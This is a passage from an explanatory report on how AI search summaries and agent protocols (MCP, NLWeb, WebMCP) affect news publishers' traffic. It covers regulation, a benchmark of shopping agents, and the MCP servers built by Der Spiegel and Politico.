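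Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to the overviews. Reddit is among the sources overviews cite most, although it does not usually rank near the top of ordinary results.

The worst figures come from publishers arguing their own case. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and wanted the CMA to act, told the regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.

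### Google's reply

Google has long said that AI Overviews don't take clicks away from websites, as Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Google argues that people search more, that total clicks have stayed roughly stable, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews were driving "over 10% more queries" of the types that show them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in how often people searched, but their estimate was imprecise, so an increase of that size is still possible. It would be far too small to make up for the lost clicks. With 0.38 clicks per search instead of 0.61, people would have to make about 60 per cent more of these searches to give websites the same number of clicks.

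The same experiment did not support Google's claim about quality. Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on sites after clicking through and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. They did not report subscriptions or purchases, so Google could still be right about those.

The claim that total clicks are stable is harder to test because only Google can see the clicks to every website. News sites could lose heavily while the total stays stable, if other sites gain. But in the experiment, total clicks to outside sites fell, including clicks to sites that aren't publishers. If the total is stable, something other than the overviews must be making up the difference, such as general growth in searching.

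Until recently, website owners could not check the effect on their own sites either. In June 2026, Google began giving them separate figures for how often their pages appeared in its AI features (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). On 1 December, it added separate figures for clicks (Southern, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026).

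### Visits from ChatGPT and other assistants

Visits from AI assistants do not seem to be making up for the losses. Similarweb found in *AI Search Trends* that visits to AI chatbots kept rising while the number of visits the chatbots sent to other sites stayed flat. Drecksler reports that by May 2026, only 6.8 per cent of ChatGPT queries on desktop computers in the United States produced an answer with a cited source.

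Even if every one of those answers led to a click on its source, that would be about 7 clicks per 100 queries. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, 40 of every 100 Google searches led to an outside site, despite the overviews. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT because many people ask it to do things they would never have used a web search for, such as drafting an email or fixing code.

After ChatGPT updated its search on 7 May 2026, the share of its American desktop visits that led to a web page rose from 25 per cent in March to nearly 60 per cent at the end of May, according to Drecksler. If that lasts, publishers could get many more visits from ChatGPT. But outside traffic estimates are least reliable for sudden jumps like this that follow a product change.

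Surveys also suggest that few readers click through from AI answers. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, the share who said they did so was no higher than 8 per cent in any of 27 markets. The figures were 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media. Those who did click from a chatbot mostly wanted to check a claim or learn more about the publication, rather than read more of the story.

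Assistants also replace some searches. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who started using chatbots made fewer web searches. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of searching, a publisher can therefore lose a visit from the search engine without getting one from ChatGPT.

### Why publishers found it hard to refuse

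Google used the same crawler for search and AI Overviews, so publishers could not block it without disappearing from the search results. A separate control, Google-Extended, covered only the use of pages in AI products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant.

On 3 June 2026, the day of the CMA's order, Google launched a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting its ordinary search ranking. It took effect on 17 June, starting in the UK, according to Digital Applied's *GSC AI Reports* (2026).

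A publisher that opts out may still regain few visits. Google can write the overview from other sites, and the publisher's link then sits below a summary that no longer mentions it. Agarwal and Sen make this objection to opt-outs in general. If every publisher opted out at once, Google would have less to summarise, but each has little reason to go first.

Opting out also gives up the visits that come through the summaries. These made up about 8 per cent of all clicks in the experiment, but the share may be much higher for some sites. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to measure this share and estimated it at 21 per cent. The site may also have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings. This is a single case without a control group, but it suggests why a publisher might hesitate to opt out.

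### The UK order and the EU investigation

The CMA could act because it had designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct. Besides the opt-out, the CMA's order requires Google to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI answers and to tell them how often people see and click their content there.

Google argued that controls for individual pages would require constant recrawling and confuse users, but later accepted that it could provide them if given nine months. Publishers wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly to strengthen their negotiating position, but the CMA decided that this would make the controls too complicated.

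The order does not require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the CMA that Google's AI summaries were too prominent for them to opt out, and asked it to speed up its work on fair payment. The CMA replied that it would monitor the effects and take further measures if needed. A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

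The European Commission is conducting an antitrust investigation but had announced no decision by the end of October 2026. Over the summer it asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's opt-out and what commercial factors would influence them, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Replies were due by 28 August. The publishers' answers may decide whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026).

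Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishers' groups have since given the Commission evidence from the launch. The Commission can fine Google up to 10 per cent of its global annual revenue in the case. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the Commission fined Google 460 million euros in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, but that this decision does not cover AI Overviews.

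### How far the erosion had gone without MCP

Step 1 of the erosion claim, that people get answers without visiting the sources, was well under way before MCP could have had any effect. Nearly all of the Wikipedia study's data predates Anthropic's announcement of MCP in late November 2024. The later experiment changed only what people saw on Google's own pages, so MCP cannot explain that result either.

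The evidence that sites lose revenue as a result (step 2) is weaker, because both studies measured visits, not income. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site funded by advertising would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did, but they based this on typical advertising prices rather than any publisher's accounts. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025. But AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years, so they can explain only part of the fall.

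Search traffic is falling anyway, so a publisher would have to compare its losses with those of similar sites that have no MCP server to find out whether its own server reduces visits.

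## NLWeb and WebMCP: two ways to make an ordinary website answer agents

NLWeb and WebMCP let an ordinary website serve agents without its owner having to design an MCP server from scratch. Microsoft's NLWeb builds the server largely from data the site already publishes. WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, instead lets a web page offer its functions to an agent in the visitor's browser.

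### NLWeb

Microsoft announced NLWeb, short for Natural Language Web, as an open project in May 2025. According to Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb*, the aim was to let people question a website in plain language, much as they would an assistant. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft wants to turn websites into AI apps with new project* explains that the software relies on formats many sites already use. One is Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling things such as a product's price or an article's author. Another is RSS, a feed that lists a site's newest items.

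Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up NLWeb for four simulated shops at the University of Mannheim. If the invented Northport Gazette set it up in much the same way, a question would go through these steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the software reads the Gazette's labelled articles and feeds. It converts each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it in an index.
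2. An assistant sends the question "Why did Northport close its trams?" to a tool called `ask`.
3. The Gazette's server converts the question into an embedding too, and looks for the articles whose numbers are closest to it.
4. The server returns the best matches as structured data with Schema.org labels.

One of the results might look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "headline": "Council votes to close tram lines",
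  "datePublished": "1958-03-12",
  "author": { "@type": "Person", "name": "R. Hale" },
  "url": "https://gazette.example/1958/03/12/trams"
}
```

Neowin's *Microsoft unveils NLWeb letting web publishers participate in the agentic web* reports that every NLWeb site also runs an MCP server, so any assistant that supports MCP can use it. Two newspapers that design their own MCP servers will probably choose different tool names, arguments and formats, and the model has to interpret each one. With NLWeb, both have the same `ask` tool and answer in the same vocabulary, Schema.org. That vocabulary also has fields for an article's publisher and licence, which MCP's plain text results lack, although an assistant can still ignore them.

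The Letter Two's *Microsoft's NLWeb Project Turns Websites into Conversational Interfaces for AI Agents* (2025) mentions at least a dozen publishers at the launch. Microsoft hoped NLWeb would do for agents what HTML, the language of web pages, did for the web. It is unclear how many sites were using it by late 2026.

Microsoft has meanwhile been selling Web IQ, a search service for agents that needs no work from website owners. It returns web results in a form that a model can cite, and according to Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026), all customers of its Azure cloud platform could use it from November 2026. *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ* (Baeke, 2026) describes a test earlier that month in which a search returned ten results in 318 milliseconds and cost 0.7 cents. Web IQ has its own MCP server, so an assistant could reach the Gazette's public pages through MCP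 even if the Gazette's staff had never heard of the protocol.

### WebMCP

Under WebMCP, a page that is open in a browser declares functions that an agent may call. The Gazette's archive page, for example, could offer its search box as a tool:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_articles",
  description: "Search the Northport Gazette, 1921 to today.",
  inputSchema: {
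    type: "object",
    properties: { query: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["query"]
  },
  execute: async (input) => {
    return await showSearchResults(input.query);
  }
});
```

The name, description and input schema have the same form as in MCP. The last part specifies which of the page's own functions the browser should run, in this case the one behind the search box. The browser keeps a list of the page's tools and shows it to the agent, which may be part of the browser, an extension or a chat window in the page. To search, the agent picks the tool and supplies the arguments, as in an MCP tool call, and the browser runs the function in the page. specification.website's *WebMCP* describes this as MCP without the messages over HTTP. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) adds that a developer can turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding a few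 attributes. The tools share the visitor's login, so a Gazette subscriber who has signed in to the website would not need to connect her account separately.

WebMCP is still experimental. The draft comes from a community group at the W3C, the main standards body for the web, and has one editor from Microsoft and two from Google. It is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one, according to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*. *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the group agreed only in May 2026 to begin early reviews by other W3C groups. Early adopters have had to rewrite their code because the draft dropped several functions and moved the interface to a different part of the browser's programming environment.

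Chrome and Edge support WebMCP through origin trials, in which a site's owner registers for a token that switches on an unfinished feature for a limited time. Nabors reported in September that Chrome's trial would run through version 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported WebMCP. She doubted Microsoft's commitment because the feature worked in Edge only if users changed a setting, but by December Microsoft was offering a trial for live sites in Edge 159 and later.

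Firefox and Safari did not support WebMCP in June 2026, according to Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, which tracks browser support. Because at least one browser maker had taken a negative position on WebMCP, the page calls it "very unlikely" that WebMCP will work in all major browsers in its current form.

In April, Web Platform DX's *navigator.modelContext* put WebMCP use at roughly 0.000 per cent of page loads. Use has probably grown since, because OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare began putting WebMCP into live products in August, as Southern reported, and OpenAI ran a competition in September to encourage developers to adopt it.

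### What changes when the page has to be open

A remote MCP server, including one built with NLWeb, can answer when nobody has a browser open, but a WebMCP tool exists only while its page is open. Each new page must register its own tools. An agent using WebMCP must therefore load the Gazette's site before it can search the archive, which gives the Gazette a visit it would not get if the agent used a remote server.

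This helps most with analytics. The page's analytics scripts run as they would for any visitor, and each tool call runs the Gazette's own code, which can record the search and what happens afterwards. A remote server would receive only the search terms. But the Gazette's visitor figures then mix people with agents, and the paper may not be able to tell them apart.

The page's advertisements also load, but they have value only if a person sees them. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, describes the user as "watching it happen", which may well be true of someone booking a flight with an agent's help. Someone with a research question might prefer to let the agent read ten newspapers in the background, and advertisers would probably object to paying for those page views.

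Whether readers see the site's branding depends a lot on how the site writes its tool. The Gazette's function could display the 1958 article on the page, under the paper's masthead, and return only a short confirmation to the agent. If it returned the full text, the agent could answer in a side panel, and the reader could look at that instead of the page. Even with the first design, the agent may read the article from the page and answer in the side panel.

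WebMCP does not bring agents to a site, so it does little for one they never visit. But it is part of a web page and cannot replace it, so of the protocols described so far, it is the least likely to encourage owners to take pages down.

### The Mannheim experiment

Steiner and colleagues compared four ways for an agent to use the same four simulated electronics shops. They stocked the shops with 4,421 real product offers taken from the web and gave the agents 91 tasks. Some tasks named a specific product, some were vague ("compact keyboards" for working remotely with a laptop), some asked for the cheapest offer, and others required the agent to fill a basket or check out.

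- **HTML:** The agent used the shops' ordinary pages, following links and filling in forms. It read a text outline of each page instead of looking at screenshots, because screenshots had made the results worse in earlier tests.
- **RAG** (retrieval-augmented generation): A search engine crawled all four shops in advance, and the agent searched its index without visiting the shops.
- **MCP:** Each shop ran its own server, with its own function names and result format.
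- **NLWeb:** Each shop answered questions in plain language and returned results in the Schema.org vocabulary.

The researchers ran each agent with four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how many tasks the agent completed perfectly, and also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision (the share of the returned offers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct offers that the agent returned):

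F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If four offers are correct and the agent returns five, including three of the correct ones, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. This gives an F1 score of 0.67, which is also the average for the HTML agents.

| Average over four models | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed perfectly | 57% | 68% | 62% | 64% |
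| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Tokens per task | 241,136 | 46,667 | 139,569 | 71,214 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Time per task | 291 s | 50 s | 62 s | 53 s |

*Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.*

The HTML agents took about five times as long as the others, because even a simple search meant opening the shop, finding the search box, filling it in and reading the page that came back. They averaged 23 steps per task. NLWeb was not meaningfully more accurate than MCP, but it used about half the tokens.

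The accuracy gap is harder to interpret than the time gap because the HTML agents had to use each shop's own text search, while the other three interfaces used a search based on embeddings. Some of the accuracy gap may come from better search, which a shop could also add to its ordinary pages to help human customers.

RAG's result matters most for deciding whether to build an interface, because the RAG agent had the highest average scores and searched using only crawled pages, with no special interface. For purchases, however, the researchers gave it ready-made basket and checkout functions, which a real search engine would not have unless the shops provided them. The crawler also had full access to the shops, whereas many real sites block crawlers or change their contents often.

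A shop thus seems to have good reason to offer an interface, both to let agents buy things and to give them prices and stock levels that would be wrong in a crawled copy. But the experiment measured whether agents found the right products, not sales. An expensive shop might lose customers by making its prices easier to compare.

The result is less encouraging for publishers with public articles. If an AI company can answer as well from a crawled copy as from the publisher's server, it has little reason to use the server, let alone pay for it. The server becomes valuable when it has something crawlers can't get, so publishers have a reason to block crawlers or move articles behind a login. This is step 3 of the erosion claim, but the experiment did not test whether publishers do it.

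### Do stronger models still need these interfaces?

If an agent can use any website as well as a person can, site owners could avoid building anything else. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a screen interface also reaches old and proprietary software that has no usable API. Steiner and colleagues themselves thought the work of building and maintaining APIs made their widespread adoption uncertain.

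Their results for GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, partly support this objection:

| GPT-5 only | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, specific products | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| F1, vague requests | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| F1, cheapest offer | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| F1, basket and checkout | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.18 | $0.09 |
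| Time per task | 522 s | 114 s | 94 s | 59 s |

On vague requests, GPT-5 did better by browsing the shops than by using MCP or NLWeb, perhaps because browsing let it see what was on offer before deciding what to look for. It did much worse at checkout when browsing, but the older GPT-4.1 got every checkout task right in HTML, so this cannot be an inherent limit of web pages.

Models have become much better at using screens since then. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best agent in the original study completed less than 12.2 per cent of tasks, while people completed 72.4 per cent. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, reached 86.0 per cent on a revised version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

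Three studies from 2026 that compare screens with structured access point in different directions:

- Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through an API. The scores were within four points of each other on all four tasks, and the screen won on two. The tasks involved things like moving through simulated buildings, on screens designed for the purpose, so ordinary websites may be harder.
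- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared agents on 440 desktop tasks. The best agent using the screen passed 59.1 per cent, and the best one using text commands passed 48.2 per cent. After the researchers improved the instructions and tools for text commands, that figure rose to 69.3 per cent, as Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract.
- *PPT-Eval* (2026) found that agents using PowerPoint through the screen were still well behind an agent that worked through code. The models in that test were older.

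Together, these results suggest that structured access no longer guarantees better answers. Much depends on how well it is designed, and a poor MCP server could easily be worse than a good web page. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents that work through text commands, found that extra ready-made tools helped weaker models substantially but gave stronger ones no consistent benefit.

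The argument based on cost and speed looks more durable. With GPT-5, browsing cost nearly three times as much as MCP and took more than five times as long. A stronger model may need fewer steps, but it still has to load and read pages designed for people. In the same phone study, agents using text commands needed 10.7 steps on average, compared with 18.6 for those using the screen. Rerunning the Mannheim test with late-2026 models would show how much of the gap remains on websites.

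Reliability is less clear-cut. A layout change can confuse an agent that looks for buttons, and a declared tool avoids that problem. Real websites also seem harder for agents than test ones. *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a headline figure of only 33 per cent on ClawBench, a test of everyday tasks on live sites.

But many failures have nothing to do with the interface, and an MCP server would not fix them. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. In July 2026, the best model completed 20.6 per cent of them, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), though newer models have come out since. Yuan, Zhou and Xiong (2026), in *OSWorld2.0*, found that agents rarely had trouble with basic screen control, but lost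 track of requirements, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work.

Owners who also want control over how agents use their sites get little of it from NLWeb or WebMCP alone. According to Microsoft's documentation, WebMCP does not prevent an agent from using a page's other buttons and forms. An NLWeb server does not keep agents off the site's public pages either, so an owner who wants them to use the official route has to block the other routes by technical means or, as Amazon has tried, in court.

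The savings in cost and time also go mainly to the AI company or its user, who pays for the tokens, while the site's owner pays to build the interface. The owner gains if agents complete more purchases, or if assistants begin to favor sites that are quick and cheap to use. Steiner and colleagues recommend that agents use an index or an API when a site has one and browse the site when it doesn't. If assistants follow that advice, a small site without an interface will stay reachable, but an agent with limited time may skip it.

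## Der Spiegel and Politico: news publishers that run their own servers

On 21 October 2026, the German news magazine Der Spiegel opened its first MCP server, which lets people search the Nazi party's membership files from inside ChatGPT or Claude. Four weeks later, the American political news organisation Politico announced a test of a server that brings its energy reporting into the assistants its business readers use. Both publishers' choices fit the Mannheim experiment, which suggested that a server is most valuable when it has something crawlers can't get.

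### From microfilm to chatbot

The files are a card index of party members. In the last days of the war, Nazi officials ordered millions of the cards destroyed, according to GIJN's *One Name at a Time*. The index survived largely because a paper mill operator, Hanns Huber, gave it to American forces instead of pulping it. For decades, anyone who wanted to know whether a relative had joined the party had to apply to Germany's Federal Archives or search microfilm at the US National Archives.

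In March 2026, the National Archives put scans of about 12 million cards online. They cover 6.6 million party members, and anyone can look through them without registering, according to DW's *Were Grandma and Grandpa Nazis?* (2026). So many people searched for relatives that they repeatedly overloaded the archive's servers, the French site La Vie des idées reports, and searching could be slow and complicated for anyone unused to such records.

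The weekly Die Zeit was the first to build a simple tool for searching scans of Nazi party membership cards. It was for subscribers, who could pay as little as one euro. Der Spiegel and the Süddeutsche Zeitung followed, and all three used AI to make the scans searchable, according to Politik & Kultur's *Zeugnis der Quellen*. *NSDAP-Mitgliedskarteien* (Pfaff, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of people were using the tools from Die Zeit and Der Spiegel by June. *Recherchetool* (Asmuth, 2026) suggests that "Was Grandpa a Nazi?" is perhaps the question of the year in Germany.

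### What the server returns

Langer (2026) describes the server in *How Der Spiegel brings the Nazi party membership files into ChatGPT*, based on interviews with the project team and her own tests. A user switches on the connector, logs in with a free Spiegel account and asks about a relative. The assistant finds matching index cards, shows the original scans and explains them using dozens of Spiegel articles.

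Ole Reissmann, Der Spiegel's head of AI, told Langer that the card search works well at every publisher that has built one. He considers the chatbot's ability to read the magazine's articles and give users pointers based on them to be new.

The articles matter because a party card reveals little about what a person did. When the website tool launched, Der Spiegel published a column in which its editor-in-chief, Dirk Kurbjuweit, wrote about a grandfather who had been in the party and in the SA, its paramilitary force. Kurbjuweit has a personnel sheet that describes the grandfather as "Good for hall brawls". A party card could show when he joined, but it probably wouldn't include a description like that.

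A model could also tell a user that her grandfather was a Nazi because it found the card of another man with the same name. Finding no card does not prove that he wasn't a member, since the party had about 8.5 million members by the end of the war and the cards cover 6.6 million. Asmuth reports that a documentation centre in Cologne now helps people with their searches and helps them question whether "Was Grandpa a Nazi?" is the right thing to ask.

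Der Spiegel therefore has good reason to guide the model, but it can't change the instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their assistants. Langer reports that the server has guardrails of its own. In general, the owner of an MCP server can guide a model in these ways:

- **The tool's description** can tell the model to ask for a date of birth before it searches.
- **The results** can include a warning about namesakes next to each card, so that the model reads both together.
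- **The server's own code** can refuse a request, for example for a list of every member in a village.
- **A file of instructions** can tell the model how to present the material. CJR describes Skill.md, a format from Anthropic in which a publisher can ask agents to keep its editorial tone, attribute quotes clearly and cite sources.

Only the refusal is certain to work, because it happens on the publisher's own server. The model may ignore the rest. Showing the scan is a useful safeguard because users can read the name and date of birth themselves.

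### Free in the chatbot, paid on the website

On Der Spiegel's website, the card search is behind the paywall. When the server opened, paying readers had already had the search for half a year, as Thaidigsmann (2026) noted that day in *Beim »Spiegel« kann man jetzt mit der Nazi-Kartei chatten*. The search also seems to have sold well, and in June Thaidigsmann (2026) wrote in *NSDAP-Kartei* that there was no longer any question that it was lucrative.

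One likely reason Der Spiegel offers the same search for free in a chatbot is that a payment would add another obstacle to a version that already takes more effort to set up. The user needs an account with an assistant and has to find the connector and log in to Der Spiegel. Gerret von Nordheim, who led the project, told Langer that the team had feared this would be too much for many people.

Der Spiegel also had less to lose by October than in April. A family search usually ends after a few names, and many of the people willing to pay for one had probably already done so. The free account gives the magazine a registered reader to whom it can later offer a subscription. Der Spiegel would have gained nothing if ChatGPT had answered from its training data or from someone else's page.

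Von Nordheim said that "interest has exceeded our expectations" and that the team's fear had been wrong. This is encouraging, but he was speaking within a week of the launch and comparing interest with low expectations, so his comment is weak evidence of how many people used the server. The most important number for other publishers is how many of the new account holders go on to subscribe, and it is too early to know that.

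Users also give up some privacy. Anyone can browse the National Archives' scans anonymously, but Der Spiegel could link searches to an account, and many people would consider a search for Nazis in their own family private.

### Politico and other servers

Politico's Energy MCP works in Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A small group of subscribers to Politico Pro Energy, a paid service for professionals, is testing it in the United States and Europe. The test runs until early 2027, so its effect on subscriptions is not yet known.

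Politico's aim appears quite different from Der Spiegel's. Its server is for readers who already pay and who need energy news all year, not for one evening. An analyst who writes her briefings with Copilot could draw on Politico's reporting without leaving Copilot, and might be less likely to cancel her subscription as a result. Renewals would then justify the server's cost, even if it never brought in a new customer.

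Politico also has competition inside the same assistants. In October 2026, Permeta launched FERC.ai, which lets users of Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT search the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's document library and get citations to its filings and decisions (Permeta, 2026). An assistant with access to those documents could summarise a new ruling, so a news story that only did the same would add little. Politico's reporting would still be valuable for what the filings leave out, such as what officials are planning and who is lobbying them.

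Hlídač státu, a Czech watchdog organisation, runs a server that offers open data on state contracts, subsidies, politicians and companies. People can use it from Claude, ChatGPT and other MCP clients, but they have to register first.

| Server | What it offers | Who can use it | What the owner probably gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der Spiegel | Nazi party cards, scans and related articles | Anyone with a free account | Registered readers, some of whom may subscribe |
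| Politico | Energy reporting | A small group of paying subscribers | A more useful subscription and more renewals |
| Hlídač státu | Open data on the Czech public sector | Anyone who registers | Wider use of its data |

All three can make sense without any payment from an AI company, whereas in a licensing deal the AI company pays the publisher for the right to use its articles. Florent Daudens, a cofounder of the company Mizal AI, argued at a journalism festival that a publisher that signs a one-off deal with OpenAI gets no "signals from the demand", so it never learns what readers want. He urged publishers to experiment with protocols instead, CJR reports. But a licence brings in a known sum, while a server costs money to build and may earn nothing. A publisher can also do both, if the licence allows it.

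### Data "not available on the open web"

Reissmann told Langer that uses like Der Spiegel's work only with "really good data that is not available on the open web". Langer thinks general news does not qualify.

Burhan Hamid, a former chief technology officer of Time who cofounded the advertising company streamr.ai, had raised the same problem more than a year earlier. In Digiday's *WTF is Model Context Protocol (MCP) and why should publishers care?* (2025), he doubted that MCP servers could give agents information they weren't already getting by crawling. He said a publisher would have to build something "more valuable than just scraping your site". He thought few publishers would make this a priority until there was a market for content sold through servers.

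For general news, Hamid's doubt looks well founded. NewsCatcher's *NewsMCP for AI Agents* describes a server that merges many reports of the same event into a single entry and returns no full articles. An assistant can get the day's news from this server, whichever newspaper reported it first. Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it, so a newspaper can do little to stop this. His doubt is weaker where a publisher manages to block crawlers, because the publisher's own server may then be the only way for an assistant to reach its articles.

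If only exclusive material earns anything through a server, publishers have a reason to keep material off public pages. Suppose a fictional newspaper, the Northport Gazette, has a public archive that earns €1,500 a month from advertisements. A server would bring in €1,500 a month if the archive were available nowhere else, but only €200 if crawlers could still copy the pages.

| Monthly income | Archive stays public | Archive closes |
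|---|---|---|
| Before AI summaries | €1,500 + €200 = €1,700 | €1,500 |
| After advertising falls by a fifth | €1,200 + €200 = €1,400 | €1,500 |

The Gazette earns more by keeping its pages open until AI summaries cut its advertising income by a fifth, which is about the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen's experiment found across all searches. After that, it earns more by closing them. In this example, the change requires both the summaries and the server, because the pages would still be worth keeping open without the summaries, and closing them would bring in nothing without the server. A protocol could therefore contribute to step 3 of the erosion claim, in which owners move their best material off public pages, even though it didn't cause the fall in traffic.

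But the real cases don't show this happening. The scans behind Der Spiegel's server were already on the open web, but there was no convenient way to search them together with the magazine's articles. Der Spiegel made these public records more valuable without withdrawing anything. The server then opened its searchable version to anyone with a free account, where people would previously have needed a subscription. Politico's test takes nothing from the public either, if the reporting it offers was already reserved for Pro subscribers.

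Public records also limit how much any one publisher can charge, because others can use the same records. Several German publishers offer searches of the same cards. Two smaller ones, Katapult and Correctiv, wanted to offer a search without a paywall, though a commentary in taz accused them of neglecting to check their sources. Sometimes an outsider can build the server. A developer known as wspringer published *arolsen-mcp*, a server that searches the Arolsen Archives' online collection of documents on Nazi persecution.

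Hlídač státu is a partial exception to Reissmann's rule because it runs a server even though its data are open. The rule seems to apply to publishers that need a server to make money or win customers. An organisation that just wants people to use its data can gain from a server even if every record is also on a public page.

The incentive may matter more for what publishers release in future than for what is already public. Reissmann said Der Spiegel was looking for the next big databases to offer, and again specified data that isn't public on the web. The public gains if nobody could search these records before, even if access requires a login, but loses if Der Spiegel would otherwise have put them on a free page. Outsiders could rarely tell which is the case, because they can't see whether a publisher would have made a free page.

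### Carrying a subscription into any assistant

Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism at Northwestern University, suggested a use for MCP servers that doesn't depend on selling data to AI companies. Someone who subscribes to The Atlantic and The New York Times would also get access to their servers and could read both publications through ChatGPT, Gemini or another assistant. He called this "content portability" in the Digiday article.

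Politico's test is close to this idea, and companies have begun to sell software for it. Froomle's *News Agent Gateway*, an MCP product, checks whether the person asking is a subscriber, applies the newspaper's paywall and returns articles under the newspaper's brand. Froomle also promises publishers attribution, though that still depends on the assistant.

Portability could help publishers and readers but disadvantage the assistant makers. If a subscription works in every major assistant, a reader can move from ChatGPT to Claude without losing her newspapers, so neither company can keep her by controlling access to them. That would weaken step 4 of the erosion claim, in which a few assistant makers decide which sources people reach. But portability requires each assistant maker to approve the newspaper's connector and keep it easy to find.

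The idea would help people without subscriptions less, since they would get answers from whatever remained public. It could also narrow what subscribers read, because searching an archive only answers the questions they ask, without showing them the stories on a front page that they would never have thought to ask about. Products such as ChatGPT Pulse and Huxe assemble news briefings without being asked, using people's calendars, emails and interests, but the assistant selects the stories instead of an editor.

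Some publishers may prefer to bring the assistant to their own site. In July 2026, Arc XP, the Washington Post's technology business, launched Ask The Source, which answers readers' questions from a publisher's own journalism. Arc XP's *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026) presents it as a way to keep the audience data, new subscribers and revenue that otherwise go to AI platforms. The publisher sees the full question and the answer, and can show a subscription offer beside them. But it only reaches readers who still visit the site, and publishers are losing those readers. A publisher could reasonably offer both its own chatbot and an MCP server, since the same archive search can supply them.

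### Learning from readers' questions

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia's journalism school produced the CJR article. The center says publishers could also use the questions their servers receive to find "data voids", topics that people ask about but on which there is little reliable information. If many searches of the Gazette's archive concerned flooding in one part of Northport and found nothing, the editor would know to assign a story about it.

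People may also be more candid with an assistant than with a search box or a journalist. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, calls this the "intimacy dividend". A newsroom could learn more from the questions people ask an assistant than from their Google search terms.

In practice, publishers would learn less than this suggests. The model usually writes the search terms that reach a server, and it may leave out the most candid parts of the user's question. It may also search elsewhere if the Gazette seems unlikely to cover flooding, and the newspaper then won't learn of the gap in its coverage. Early users of connectors are probably not typical readers either. And some queries, such as the thousands of surnames that Der Spiegel's server presumably receives, reveal a lot about the people asking but little about what to report.

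The Tow Center emphasises that both publishers and AI companies have to adopt the protocols. Publishers must pay for the technical work, including making their coverage machine-readable, and AI companies must use the official route. The companies have some reason to, since data straight from a publisher may be cleaner and easier to summarise correctly, but they can often take the same articles without asking. Lucky Gunasekara, the founder of Miso.ai, argued at the festival where Daudens spoke that there will be no fair market while "a black market exists". CJR concludes that real change will require regulation and enforcement.

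### What assistants do with the news

A server lets a publisher control what an assistant receives, but the assistant still writes the answer. In 2025, assistants often got the news wrong or credited the wrong source.

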